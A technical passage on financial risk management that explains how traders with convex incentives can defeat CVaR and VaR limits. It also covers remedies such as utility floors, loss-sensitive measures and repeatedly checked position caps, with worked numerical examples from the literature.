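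In a complete market, the condition is the earlier one, that the pricing density dQ/dP reaches 1/p with positive probability. Armstrong and Brigo prove this by showing that no other payoff does better than the digital option. Given any position with a CVaR of zero and a fixed maximum loss, the trader can concentrate the losses in the scenarios where cover is most expensive. This leaves the CVaR unchanged, can only lower the price, and produces a payoff with just two values.

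Black–Scholes markets satisfy this condition, but with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, the density reaches 100 only in scenarios with a combined probability of less than 1 in 10^15. A trader could not build a position on such unlikely events, so the practical question is what traded options cost.

### A test with S&P 500 options

Armstrong and Brigo looked for rho-arbitrage in options on the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. For each day in the week of 10 February 2014, they collected the bid and ask prices of all exchange-traded options that expired on 22 March. The trader in their test buys and sells options at these prices and holds them to expiry. Unlike the Black–Scholes calculation, the test therefore counts the gap between bid and ask prices as a transaction cost and allows only contracts that really existed.

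They then searched for the portfolio with the lowest CVaR among all those that cost nothing or less. If that CVaR is negative, a rho-arbitrage exists. The search is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve quickly, so they could repeat it at different tail levels p to find the lowest p at which a rho-arbitrage exists. A lower p makes the limit stricter because CVaR then averages over a worse set of outcomes.

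Calculating CVaR also requires a probability model for the index at expiry, and Armstrong and Brigo tried two. The first was a GARCH(1,1) model, in which volatility changes from day to day depending on recent returns. They fitted it to historical data and simulated a million returns, running the calculation twice to gauge the sampling error. The second was a mixture of two normal distributions that they fitted to the option prices.

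| Date in 2014 | Lowest p, GARCH run 1 | Lowest p, GARCH run 2 | Lowest p, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | < 0.01% | 0.19% | < 0.01% |
| 11 February | 0.29% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| 12 February | 0.33% | 0.39% | < 0.01% |
| 13 February | < 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| 14 February | 0.26% | < 0.30% | < 0.01% |

Every figure is below 0.4%, so CVaR limits at 1% or 2.5% would have been ineffective on all five days under either model. The exact figures are less reliable than this conclusion, because the worst 0.01% of a million simulated returns contains only 100 returns and the two GARCH runs disagree widely on 10 and 11 February.

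The mixture model gives the most extreme results, although Armstrong and Brigo chose it to make the actual and pricing probabilities nearly equal, not as a realistic forecast. If the fit had been perfect, the density would have been 1 everywhere and no rho-arbitrage could have existed, so the results must come from small errors in the fit. In the far tail, a tiny absolute error can make an option's market price many times its value under the model.

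The test therefore cannot show whether buyers overpaid for crash protection or the models underestimated the chance of a crash. The difference is crucial to the trader's true profits but does not affect whether the trader passes the limit. A bank calculates CVaR with its own model, so its traders can exploit errors in the model as well as real mispricing in the market. Armstrong and Brigo conclude that the answer depends heavily on the model the risk manager selects, and that the failure of CVaR limits is not just a product of idealized markets.

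The evidence covers one index in one week, and calling a limit "ineffective" still assumes that traders can deal in unlimited quantities at the quoted prices. Real quotes apply to a limited number of contracts, and a cap on positions would also stop traders from scaling up. The test does show that a trader using ordinary options could have built positions that could lose money but showed no risk by a standard CVaR calculation.

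### Putting a floor under expected utility

Armstrong and Brigo propose a limit on expected utility instead. The risk manager chooses a utility function u_R that is zero for gains and −(−x)^g for losses, with g above 1, and requires E[u_R(X)] ≥ −K. With g = 2, this caps the average squared loss at K. In the scaling example, a cap of 100 lets the trader hold about 10 units, with a possible loss of 1,000. Holding 20 units would require a cap of 400.

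This limit stops the scaling because the penalty grows faster than the position. Suppose a position loses at least ε with probability δ. If the trader holds λ units, these losses contribute at most −δ(λε)^g to expected utility, and gains can't offset them because they add nothing to u_R. Other concave functions work too, as long as u_R(−λ)/λ goes to minus infinity as λ grows. They may give some credit for gains, but because a concave function lies below some straight line, that credit grows at most in proportion to λ, while the penalty grows faster. Scaling up a rho-arbitrage that can lose money therefore drives the trader's expected utility to infinity and the risk manager's to minus infinity.

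Armstrong and Brigo proved that, in a market with a finite number of assets and no gap between buying and selling prices, a floor of this kind is ineffective only if the market contains a true arbitrage. If the trader could reach unlimited expected payoffs, the set of permitted portfolios would be unbounded. Because the set is convex, the trader could then scale up some portfolio without limit and never break the floor. But the floor rules out any portfolio that can lose once it is scaled up far enough, so this portfolio must never lose, which makes it a true arbitrage.

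A complete market is a harder test, because the trader can also make the disaster rarer. Under a CVaR limit, the largest permitted loss grows like 1/a as the disaster's probability a falls. The trader can therefore keep selling cover with the same fair value, while buyers pay a rising multiple of that value. Under the utility floor, the largest permitted loss is (K/a)^(1/g), which grows more slowly. With g = 2 and K = 100, a trader can lose 1,000 in a disaster with a probability of 0.01%, or 10,000 in one with a probability of 0.0001%. The fair value of the cover falls from 0.1 to 0.01. In the Black–Scholes market with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, buyers pay 9.1 times fair value for the first and 16.4 times for the second, so making the disaster rarer cuts the trader's income from 0.91 to 0.16.

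The floor fails only if the multiple rises quickly enough to make up for the shrinking fair value. Armstrong and Brigo found that it constrains the trader exactly when

E[(dQ/dP)^(g/(g−1))]

is finite, where the average uses the actual probabilities. In Black–Scholes markets, this holds for every g above 1. From their solution we can also work out the most cash that a trader can raise by taking on losses, which in the Black–Scholes market is K^(1/g) × exp(S²/(2(g − 1))), where S is the Sharpe ratio. For K = 1 and S = 0.6, the figures are:

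| Exponent g | Power of dQ/dP that needs a finite average | Most cash the trader can raise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 6.0 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 66 million |

Armstrong and Brigo stress that even a modestly concave function can work, but the resulting limit may be very weak. The exponent of 1.01 in the last row satisfies the theorem but would hardly restrain anyone, while exponents of 1.5 and 2 give real protection in this market.

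The result also requires the trader to be what Armstrong and Brigo call "difficult to satisfy", meaning that no finite amount of money is enough to reach the trader's maximum utility. A risk-neutral trader in a Black–Scholes market fails this requirement, because any positive budget can buy payoffs in the cheapest scenarios, where dQ/dP is close to zero, and push the expected payoff as high as desired. No limit on losses can prevent this, but the trader is only buying unlikely, large payoffs and can lose no more than the budget.

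### Sensitivity to large losses

Utility floors are one example of a wider class. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, define the property that these limits share. A measure is sensitive to large losses if every position that can lose money has positive measured risk once it is large enough:

if P(X < 0) > 0, then ρ(λX) > 0 for all sufficiently large λ.

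A small position with some chance of a loss may still pass, so the property is far less strict than a ban on all possible losses, which would make banking and insurance too expensive. For a positively homogeneous measure, however, the property is equivalent to that ban, because ρ(λX) has the same sign as ρ(X) at every scale λ > 0. CVaR is positively homogeneous and accepts some positions that can lose money, so it lacks the property. For example, at p = 2.5%, a position that loses 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise gains 1 has a CVaR of (0.01 − 0.015)/0.025 = −0.2, and a million units have a CVaR of −200,000.

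CVaR has only a weaker form of the property, which *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2022) applies to positions that break even on average. The CVaR of a risky position is always greater than its average loss, so CVaR is positive for any gamble with an average payoff of zero or less. A CVaR limit therefore caps the size of fair or losing gambles, but may allow a favorable gamble of any size. VaR lacks even this weaker form, since a position that loses 1 with a probability below p and otherwise pays nothing has a VaR of zero at every scale.

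CVaR gives a favorable gamble some credit for its gains. Herdegen and colleagues argue that whether the gamble deserves that credit depends on who receives the gains. A bank's creditors suffer if it fails but have no direct share in its surplus, so a larger gain in good years does not compensate them for a larger shortfall in a bad one. The same is true of any principal who bears the losses in a disaster while someone else keeps most of the profit.

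To find measures that don't fail when positions are scaled up, Herdegen and Khan replace positive homogeneity with a weaker rule. A measure is star-shaped if ρ(λX) ≥ λρ(X) for every λ of at least 1, so that doubling a position at least doubles its risk. The name refers to the set of acceptable positions, which forms a star around zero because every smaller version of an acceptable position is also acceptable. All coherent measures are star-shaped, but a star-shaped measure may also rise faster than the position. For a broad class of these measures, Herdegen and Khan proved that a measure rules out strong rho-arbitrage in every market with a finite number of assets and no true arbitrage if and only if it is sensitive to large losses. We can test for this sensitivity by calculating ρ(λX)/λ for increasingly large λ. The ratio should approach the largest possible loss on one unit of the position.

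They also propose a replacement for CVaR, which they call Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall. It does not rely on a single tail level. A position is acceptable if

CVaR_p(X) ≤ b(1/p − 1) for every p between 0 and 1,

where b sets how strict the limit is. With b = 1, the CVaR may be at most 99 at p = 1% and at most 9,999 at p = 0.01%. In the scaling example, the trader can hold 101 units, at which point the disaster would cost 9,999. Any more would break the limit at p = 0.01%, although the CVaR at 1% would still be zero. Herdegen and Khan show that the new measure is no harder to compute than CVaR.

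This protection does not extend to complete markets with an unbounded density. The limit allows a loss of about b/a in a disaster of probability a, so the trader can again make the disaster rarer while keeping the fair value of the cover at b. In the Black–Scholes market with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and b = 1, this finances a gain of about 9.1 at a = 0.01% and 16.4 at a = 0.0001%, and the gain keeps rising as a falls. Sensitivity to large losses therefore restrains traders who can only scale their positions, but restraining those who can design payoffs requires a limit under which the permitted loss grows more slowly than 1/a, as it does with the utility floor.

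Herdegen and colleagues show how to repair a VaR limit or chance constraint in a similar way. The risk manager sets a maximum probability for every size of loss, and this maximum shrinks to zero as the loss grows. If it shrinks like 1/loss², the largest loss permitted with probability a grows only like 1/√a as a falls, the same rate as under a cap on average squared losses.

The failure comes from combining positive homogeneity with credit for gains, not from positive homogeneity alone. A cap on the average loss that ignores gains is also positively homogeneous, yet it prevents unlimited scaling because every extra unit uses up more of the allowance. (It is not a coherent measure, since it violates the rule about adding cash.) But the cap still allows losses to grow like 1/a, so it fails against a trader who can make disasters rarer.

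### The costs of a stricter limit

A risk manager who adopts a utility floor has to choose both g and K, and the mathematics determines neither. The units can also be awkward. A CVaR of 50 million dollars is an amount of money that a bank can hold as capital, whereas an average squared loss is in squared dollars. Shortfall risk measures, which Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied introduced in 2002, fix the units by measuring how much cash the bank would have to add for the position to meet the floor. Choosing g and K still requires a judgment about how much worse a loss of 1,000 is than a loss of 100. A CVaR limit also contains such a judgment, since it counts losses within the tail in proportion to their size.

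All of these limits rely on estimated probabilities, and nobody can estimate the probability of a very rare disaster well. Suppose a bank judges a disaster to be 100 times less likely than it really is. A cap on the average loss then lets the trader hold 100 times as many units as it would with the correct probability. A cap on the average squared loss allows only 10 times as many, because the permitted number depends on the square root of the probability. A higher g makes the limit less vulnerable to such errors, but also brings it closer to the worst-case measure, which forbids almost everything. If the model gives the disaster a probability of zero, even a very high g offers no protection.

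Positively homogeneous limits are also attractive in practice because, unlike the alternatives, they let a regulator set requirements in proportion to a firm's size, which seems to treat large and small firms alike. Artzner and colleagues warned that if combining two businesses raised the total capital requirement, a firm might split itself into separate companies to avoid the increase. Armstrong and Brigo reply that this argument has been somewhat weaker since the financial crisis. In their view, a large institution should be able to manage risk more effectively, so a regulator can reasonably ask more of it. They add that limits must become stricter with size to work in every market.

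Splitting a firm into affiliates can still weaken the recommended limits. Under a cap of 100 on the average squared loss, one firm can hold about 10 units of the position in the scaling example. Ten affiliates, each under the same cap, could hold about 101 units between them, and the same disaster would hit them all at once. A regulator using such a limit would have to add up the positions of related companies before applying it.

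## What limits achieve when losses are capped

The strategies that defeat a CVaR limit need losses that can grow without bound, which many agents cannot produce. A company that invests a fixed pool of assets, and cannot sell insurance if it would be unable to pay the claims, can lose no more than it has. This caps the total loss, whereas limited liability alone caps only the agent's share. When total losses are capped, tail-risk limits do constrain agents with convex incentives, making disasters rarer but usually no less severe.

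### An ordinary investor under a VaR limit

Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro's *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) shows that a VaR limit can make large losses larger, even for an investor with no taste for gambling. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* (Chen, Stadje and Zhang, 2020) extends that work to firms with convex incentives.

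We can reproduce Basak and Shapiro's result in a Black–Scholes market with a riskless rate of 3% and a stock with an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%. Without a limit, an investor with logarithmic utility and assets of 100 would have a 25% chance of ending the year below 90. If a limit permits only a 1% chance, the investor ends with exactly 90 in the scenarios between the worst 1% and the worst 32%, and funds this by accepting about 5% less in every other scenario. These include the worst 1%, where protecting assets does not help meet the limit. At the boundary of the worst 1%, the investor ends with 56 instead of 59.

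Basak and Shapiro recommended a cap on the shortfall below a fixed floor F, valued at market prices:

E[ξ(F − X)⁺] ≤ ε,

where X is the final value of the assets, (F − X)⁺ is the shortfall when X is below F and zero otherwise, and ξ is the pricing density multiplied by a discount for interest. Under this cap, the investor ends up with more in the worst scenarios than without a limit.

This measure takes the shortfall from a fixed amount of money and weights each scenario by its price, whereas standard CVaR averages over a fixed share p of outcomes without weighting by price. Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020) compare the two in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures*, a later version of their study, and report that a standard CVaR limit, like a VaR limit, leaves an ordinary investor with less in the worst scenarios. Standard CVaR gives a loss of 1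 the same weight throughout the tail, but protection costs most in the worst part of it, so the investor buys protection where it is cheaper. Weighting losses by their price removes this incentive.

### Concavification

Suppose a firm owes its creditors 100 at the end of the year, and its managers care only about the surplus left for the owners after the firm pays that debt. If the owners have square-root utility, the firm's utility from final assets x is √(x − 100) when x is above 100 and zero otherwise. This curve bends upward at 100, even though the owners are averse to risk.

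Economists solve problems like this by concavification. They replace the utility curve with its concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. Here, the envelope is a straight line from zero to the point where the line just touches the original curve. At this tangent point, the slope of the line equals the slope of the curve:

√(x − 100)/x = 1/(2√(x − 100)), which gives x = 200.

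Above 200, the envelope and the original curve are the same.

| Assets held for certain | Utility | Envelope | Gamble that reaches the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2.5 | 25% chance of 200, otherwise 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 50% chance of 200, otherwise 0 |
| 150 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 75% chance of 200, otherwise 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | none needed |
| 300 | 14.1 | 14.1 | none needed |

The firm would rather have a 75% chance of 200 than 150 for certain, even though 150 is enough to pay every creditor. For any certain amount between 0 and 200, the firm prefers a gamble that pays either 0 or 200 and has the same average.

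In a complete market, the firm can create this gamble by choosing which scenarios to win in. Along the straight part of the envelope, each extra unit of assets adds the same 0.05 to utility, but its price differs between scenarios. The firm therefore raises its assets to at least 200 in the cheaper scenarios and cuts them to zero in the expensive ones, which are mostly market slumps. Its assets never end up between 0 and 200, where the envelope lies above the true curve, so this solution also solves the original problem.

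A risk limit complicates the method because it can force the firm to hold an amount inside the gap. Chen and colleagues therefore split the problem into pieces, find the best choice for each, and compare those choices.

### A firm that cares only about its surplus

Chen and colleagues use the same market and the same square-root utility in their numerical examples. We apply their solution to a firm that starts the year with assets of 100. If the firm earned the riskless rate, it could pay its creditors in full and leave about 3 for the owners. The table compares what it does without a limit and under two VaR limits, each allowing at most a 1% chance of finishing below a floor.

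| | No limit | Floor of 90 | Floor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that creditors receive nothing | 49% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that they receive 90 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Chance that they receive the full 100 | 51% | 66% | 99% |
| Market value of the debt today | 40 | 91 | 95 |
| Owners' expected utility | 6.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Without a limit, the firm comes close to betting everything on a coin toss. Both limits cut the chance of a total loss to exactly the permitted 1% and sharply reduce the owners' expected utility. These limits are effective by the definition used for traders.

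When a total loss occurs, the creditors still get nothing. The firm has no reason to leave them anything, because the owners would receive none of it and the scenario already counts as a failure under the limit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the limits do not really protect creditors in default. The limits do not make the loss in default smaller, but they make default rarer, so the debt is worth more than twice as much with a limit as without one.

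A floor even slightly below the debt can also make small defaults common. With the floor at 90, the firm holds exactly 90 in a third of all cases, and creditors lose a tenth of what they are owed. Chen and colleagues note that regulators usually set the floor at or close to the debt, and that the effective floor is lower when an insurer has a grace period to recover.

The results assume that the owners' utility is finite when the surplus is zero. If it fell to minus infinity as the surplus approached zero, as logarithmic utility does, the firm would never default and would not need a limit. The model also assumes a complete market and known probabilities.

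### Why VaR and CVaR limits can have the same effect

Chen and colleagues found that for every VaR limit with a floor no higher than the tangent point, some cap on the price-weighted shortfall leads the firm to choose the same portfolio. For example, with a debt of 100 and a floor of 90, a VaR limit at 0.5% has the same effect as capping that shortfall at 0.87% of the firm's starting assets. A later version of their paper extends the result to standard CVaR and to a shortfall cap that uses actual probabilities.

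The VaR and shortfall limits coincide because a disaster always costs this firm the same amount. A VaR limit caps the probability of the disaster. A shortfall limit caps that probability multiplied by the size of the loss, which also caps the probability because the size is fixed.

For standard CVaR, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the firm's assets must average at least A over the worst share p of outcomes. The firm loses everything with probability a and holds F in the rest of that tail, so (p − a)F = pA, and

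a = p(1 − A/F).

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the assets must average at least 90 over the worst 1% of outcomes, and the firm holds 120 in the part of the tail where it survives. The formula gives a = 0.25%, so a VaR limit that requires assets of at least 120 with 99.75% probability (99.7% in their rounding) produces the same portfolio.

The firm can raise the permitted disaster probability by holding more in the rest of the tail, since CVaR lets good outcomes in the tail offset bad ones. But a stays below p however large F is, whereas in the unlimited-loss theorem the trader could also make the disaster larger. Zhang (2023), in *Non-concave portfolio optimization with Average Value-at-Risk*, solves the standard CVaR problem by a different method and reaches the same conclusion, that the limit lowers the probability of default without eliminating it. Zhang also finds that creditors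 get poor protection when the firm starts with few assets. How much default remains depends on how strict the limit is. In Zhang's example, the worst 10% of outcomes must average at least 40 on a debt of 100, so a firm that holds 120 in the rest of the tail can still have a 6.7% probability of losing everything.

A regulator who moves from VaR to CVaR may not change how a firm with capped losses behaves if the new limit is about as strict as the old one. Chen and colleagues call the measures "as good as or as bad as each other". CVaR is generally stricter at the same tail level, but a regulator could get the same result by lowering the permitted probability under VaR.

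The equivalence no longer holds when the floor is above the tangent point. The limit then affects outcomes at which the firm is already cautious, and the firm behaves more like Basak and Shapiro's investor. Chen and colleagues give the example of a firm with assets of 600, a debt of 100 and a floor of 250 that it may miss with a probability of 0.5%. Without a limit, this firm would have a less than 0.06% chance of losing everything, and the VaR limit makes its strategy riskier.

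### When options make a manager more cautious

Stock options also give managers a convex payoff, since options are worthless below a set price, the strike, and gain value above it. But they need not make managers take more risk. Jennifer Carpenter's *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (2000) uses concavification to find the best strategy for a risk-averse fund manager paid with a call option on the fund. Under this strategy, the option ends up either well above the strike or worthless, as the gap in the envelope implies. Yet the manager sometimes chooses lower volatility than when investing personal money, and giving the manager more options reduces volatility further.

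Stephen Ross gave a general explanation in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004). He proved that no pay schedule makes every expected-utility maximizer more willing to take risks. Let f(x) be the manager's pay when the firm is worth x, and let A be the manager's absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, a standard measure of how strongly a person dislikes small gambles. The manager's risk aversion toward the firm's value is then

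A(f(x)) f′(x) − f″(x)/f′(x).

The last term, the effect of convexity, always pushes toward more risk. But f′ measures how much of each change in the firm's value reaches the manager, so holding more options magnifies the gamble and makes a risk-averse manager more careful. The schedule also moves the manager to a different level of wealth, where A may be higher or lower. Options make the manager more willing to take risks only where convexity outweighs the other two effects combined.

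For a manager with a salary w and a share n of the firm's value above the strike K, we can work this out directly. If the manager's relative risk aversion (A multiplied by wealth) is a constant γ, then above the strike the manager treats proportional changes in the firm's value x as someone would with a relative risk aversion of

γx/(x − K + w/n).

This is higher than γ whenever nK exceeds w, meaning that the stock covered by the options is worth more at the strike price than the salary. Take γ = 1.5, w = 0.02, n = 0.05 and K = 1. When the firm is worth 2, the manager behaves like someone with a relative risk aversion of 2.1. Doubling the options raises this to 2.5, while doubling the salary instead lowers it to 1.7.

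The manager is cautious when the fund's value is well above the strike. Near or below the strike, convexity dominates, and in Carpenter's model the fund's percentage volatility grows without limit as its value approaches zero. The caution also requires a risk-averse manager. For a risk-neutral agent, such as the trader who earns a bonus but doesn't share in losses, A is zero and nothing offsets the convexity.

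### How a high floor can cause more bankruptcies

*Non-concave Corporate Management with Option Incentives under Value-at-Risk Constraint* (Li, Lyu and Wei, 2026) studies this kind of pay under a VaR limit. The manager receives a salary and options, chooses how risky the firm's projects are, and can also raise the firm's value through effort, which the manager dislikes. The limit requires the firm's final value to reach a floor with a given probability.

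Their baseline case uses the pay package above for a firm that is worth 1 today and has one year to run. The tangent point is 1.82, so without a limit the manager aims for a final value of either zero or at least 1.82. We can calculate the chance of bankruptcy from their solution:

| Floor for the firm's value | Required chance of reaching it | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 34% |
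| 0.9 | 95% | 5% |
| 1.3 | 80% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 40% |

The floors of 0.9 and 1.3 work as they did for the surplus-driven firm, and reduce bankruptcy to the permitted level. The floor of 2.5 increases it. Without a limit, the firm would reach 2.5 only about 11% of the time. To reach it 60% of the time, the manager needs much more value in middling scenarios, and works about 50% harder to produce some of it. The manager gets the rest by giving up the largest gains in good times and by letting the firm go bankrupt in some bad scenarios where it would otherwise have survived with a value of at least 1.82. A year-end value of 1.82 misses the floor just as zero does, so preserving it does not help the manager meet the limit.

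Li and colleagues proved that a binding limit always reduces the chance of bankruptcy if the floor is below the tangent point. With a higher floor, the effect depends on the permitted probability of missing it. If that probability is lower than the chance of bankruptcy without a limit, here 34%, the limit still makes bankruptcy less likely. If it is higher, bankruptcy can become more likely. The paper's conclusion associates the danger with a low permitted probability, but the proved result points to a high one. The limit is therefore most harmful when it works more like a performance target than a safety rule, with a high floor that the manager is allowed to miss often.

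A strict limit can also change how much risk the manager takes during the year. Li and colleagues examine project risk at the halfway point, with floors from 0.9 to 1.9 and permitted failure rates from 1% to 20%. Stricter limits reduce risk-taking when the firm is doing well or moderately well, but the manager's riskiest choices then come when the firm is doing worse. When the limit is strict enough, the manager of a firm in serious trouble takes on more risk, which Li and colleagues call "gambling for recovery". Safe projects can no longer lift the firm to the floor in time, but riskier ones might, because their results vary more and because, in this model, they have higher expected returns.

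The limit applies only to the outlook at the start of the year, so gambling in this way after bad news does not break it. Planning to gamble is part of how the manager meets the limit.

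## Limits that are checked throughout trading

Trading firms usually check their limits at least once a day, so a trader who takes too much risk in June fails the check then, regardless of the plan made in January. Armstrong and colleagues asked whether repeated checks can restrain a tail-risk-seeking trader when a CVaR limit on final wealth cannot. They found that the checks restrain a trader who holds only cash and the underlying stock, but not one who can also trade derivatives freely.

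### From a risk limit to a position cap

The trader works in a Black–Scholes market and chooses at every moment how much money, Π, to hold in the stock. Because the risk manager doesn't know what the trader will do next, the manager assumes that Π will stay the same over a window of length Δ, calculates the distribution of losses over that window, and requires its VaR or CVaR to be at most R. The manager repeats this calculation throughout trading, using the trader's current position each time.

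At zero interest, the gain over the window has a normal distribution with mean μΔΠ and standard deviation σ√Δ|Π|. The CVaR formula for normal returns then gives, for a trader who owns the stock,

(E(p)σ√Δ − μΔ) Π ≤ R,

where E(p) is 2.665 at p = 1%. The bracket is the measured risk of each dollar held in the stock. If it is positive, the limit amounts to a cap on the position:

Π ≤ R/(E(p)σ√Δ − μΔ).

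A trader who shorts the stock faces a cap of R/(E(p)σ√Δ + μΔ). This cap is lower if the stock has a positive expected return, because a short seller loses that return on average.

In Armstrong and colleagues' main numerical example, the stock has a 15% expected annual return and 25% volatility, the window is 30 days of a 250-day trading year, and p is 1%. If R equals the trader's starting capital, the trader can own stock worth up to 4.7 times that capital, or sell short up to 4.0 times. A VaR limit works the same way, with 2.326 in place of 2.665. A VaR limit of 0.86 caps stock ownership at the same level as a CVaR limit of 1, so the choice between the two measures matters much less here than how often the manager checks.

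### The Sharpe-ratio condition

The cap exists only if each dollar of stock has positive measured risk. For a stock with a positive expected return, this means that

μ/σ < E(p)/√Δ.

The left side is the stock's Sharpe ratio over one year. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the limit is effective exactly when the size of this ratio is below the constant on the right. (By effective they mean that, at every moment before the end, there is some level of wealth from which the limit lowers the trader's best expected utility.) Here is the constant for several windows, with VaR for comparison:

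| Window | CVaR, p = 1% | CVaR, p = 2.5% | VaR, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trading day | 42.1 | 37.0 | 36.8 |
| 10 trading days | 13.3 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| 30 trading days | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The stock in the example has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, far below 7.7. The exact formula also includes the interest rate, but a rate of 5% changes the constant for a one-year window by only about 0.01%.

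R does not appear in the condition because both measures are positively homogeneous. The limit caps the position exactly when a dollar of stock has positive risk, whatever the value of R.

Once the condition holds, the maximum position depends on R and the length of the window. With R equal to starting capital, the trader in the example can own stock worth 7.9 times that capital under a ten-day window and 4.7 times under a 30-day window. Shortening the window therefore makes the limit more certain to bind, but it also allows a larger position when the limit binds, unless the manager lowers R.

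With several stocks, the best available mix must meet the condition. Two uncorrelated stocks with Sharpe ratios of 0.6 each give a combined ratio of 0.85. For the 30-day limit to fail, their correlation would have to be about −0.99. One stock would then almost perfectly hedge the other, and the trader could earn a return with hardly any measured risk.

The cap depends on the stock's volatility, which is easier to estimate than the probability of a very rare disaster. But a manager who estimates the volatility at half its true value will allow positions roughly twice as large as intended.

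### Why the cap stops the digital option

In a complete market, a trader can reproduce an option's payoff by continually adjusting a holding of stock. Someone who trades only stock and cash can therefore still obtain the payoff of the digital option that defeats a limit on final wealth. A cap on position size prevents this because the required stock holding can become enormous.

Take the earlier trader who sold 1,100 contracts, each paying 1 million dollars if a stock with a volatility of 15% fell by more than about 38% within a year. To copy that position at the start, the trader needs to own about 23 million dollars of stock. If the stock later falls to the level that triggers the payment, the required holding is roughly

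1,100 × 0.4/(σ√τ) million dollars,

where τ is the time left. With one trading day to go, this is about 46 billion dollars. A CVaR limit of 10 million with a 30-day window caps the holding at 78 million. The trader can begin the strategy without breaking the limit but cannot carry it through in the one situation that matters, and knows this from the start.

If the Sharpe ratio is above the constant, the limit does not cap how much stock the trader can own. Replicating the digital option requires owning stock but never shorting it, so the whole strategy passes every check, which is why the condition is exact.

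### All-or-nothing risk-taking under the cap

Even an effective limit leaves the trader's preferences unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues show this most clearly when the stock earns no more than the riskless rate, so the trader has no investment reason to hold it. The best strategy is then to take the largest permitted position whenever wealth is below a certain boundary and sell everything once wealth reaches it. The boundary is above zero and falls toward zero as the end of the period approaches, so a trader who is behind always takes the maximum risk, and one who is slightly ahead may keep gambling if enough time remains.

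We can see how much R matters by following a trader with a simpler rule. This trader starts at zero, takes the largest permitted position until 1 million ahead, and then stops. The limit is on CVaR at p = 1% over 30 trading days, and amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Limit R | Chance of getting 1 ahead within a year | Average loss otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 93% | 12.6 |
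| 100 | 99.3% | 135 |

With a loose limit, the trader can closely recreate the digital option, but with a tight limit, the trader doesn't have enough time to recover from losses by betting again. The stock's volatility makes no difference, because the trader holds more of a less volatile stock.

A lower R, a lower tail level p or a longer window reduces the size of the trader's bets and the range of wealth in which the trader gambles. A shorter trading period also narrows this range, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest that firms could evaluate performance over shorter periods. But their model has only one period, so it leaves out the new chance to gamble that a trader would get when the next period starts.

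When the stock has a positive expected return, the trader still takes the maximum position after losses and is most cautious with a small gain. At larger gains, under the power formula used for S-shaped utility, the position grows with wealth until it reaches the cap again, while under an exponential version it levels off.

### When the limit leaves the manager worse off

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether an effective limit also protects the firm. They gave the manager a concave utility function, −e^(−x), and calculated the certain wealth that the manager would value as much as the result of the trader's strategy. The trader starts with capital of 1, has square-root utility for gains, and feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain.

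If R is close to zero, the trader can hardly trade and the manager's figure stays near 1. As R increases, the manager's figure first rises slightly, because the trader takes a modest position in a stock with a good expected return, and then falls. Once R passes about 130% of starting capital, the manager would have been better off if the trader had not traded. The trader's figure keeps rising with R. As R grows without bound, the trader's figure goes to infinity and the manager's goes to minus infinity.

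This limit is very loose. It allows the trader to own stock worth 6.1 times starting capital, and to lose more than that capital on average in the worst 1% of 30-day windows. An ordinary trading limit would be far lower. The threshold of 130% depends on the stock's expected return of 15% and on how strongly the manager dislikes risk. If the stock offered no excess return, every gamble would make the manager worse off.

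### Risk-averse traders

Repeated checks also remove the problem that Basak and Shapiro found for ordinary investors, who can end up with larger losses in the worst scenarios under a VaR limit on final wealth. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, re-evaluated the limit throughout trading and found that it always makes a risk-averse trader take less risk and makes extreme losses less likely. In their model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', every CVaR limit has an equivalent VaR limit.

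Their method holds the composition of the portfolio fixed over the window, which in practice is two weeks, according to Moreno–Bromberg, Pirvu and Réveillac, in *CRRA Utility Maximization under Dynamic Risk Constraints*. We can apply this to the investor with logarithmic utility from the earlier Basak and Shapiro example, who starts with 100 and would normally hold 125% of wealth in stock. Suppose a manager requires the ten-day VaR at p = 1% to stay below 5% of current wealth:

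| | No limit | VaR limit on final wealth | VaR limit checked throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth in stock | 125% | varies | 57% |
| Chance of ending the year below 90 | 25% | 1% | 9% |
| Wealth at the boundary of the worst 1% | 59 | 56 | 81 |

The limit on final wealth is better at keeping wealth above 90, its stated purpose. The repeated limit allows more small losses but makes severe losses much smaller, because the investor can't pay for protection in one scenario by accepting more risk in another.

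The same kind of reduction occurs in more general markets. Pirvu and Žitković (2007) proved in *Maximizing the Growth Rate under Risk Constraints* that an investor who wants the highest long-run growth rate responds best to a repeated limit by scaling down the whole portfolio and keeping its proportions. This investor behaves like a more risk-averse one. A trader with convex incentives who is behind instead takes as much risk as the same cap allows.

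Limits on final wealth still shift risk between situations, even when they make an investor safer overall. In *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (Hu, Pesenti and Shi, 2026), investors under such a limit reduce their stock holdings after bad results but maintain them after good ones, and may increase them near the end. This is the opposite of gambling to recover losses, but these investors don't have convex incentives.

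### Caps and S-shaped utility in later work

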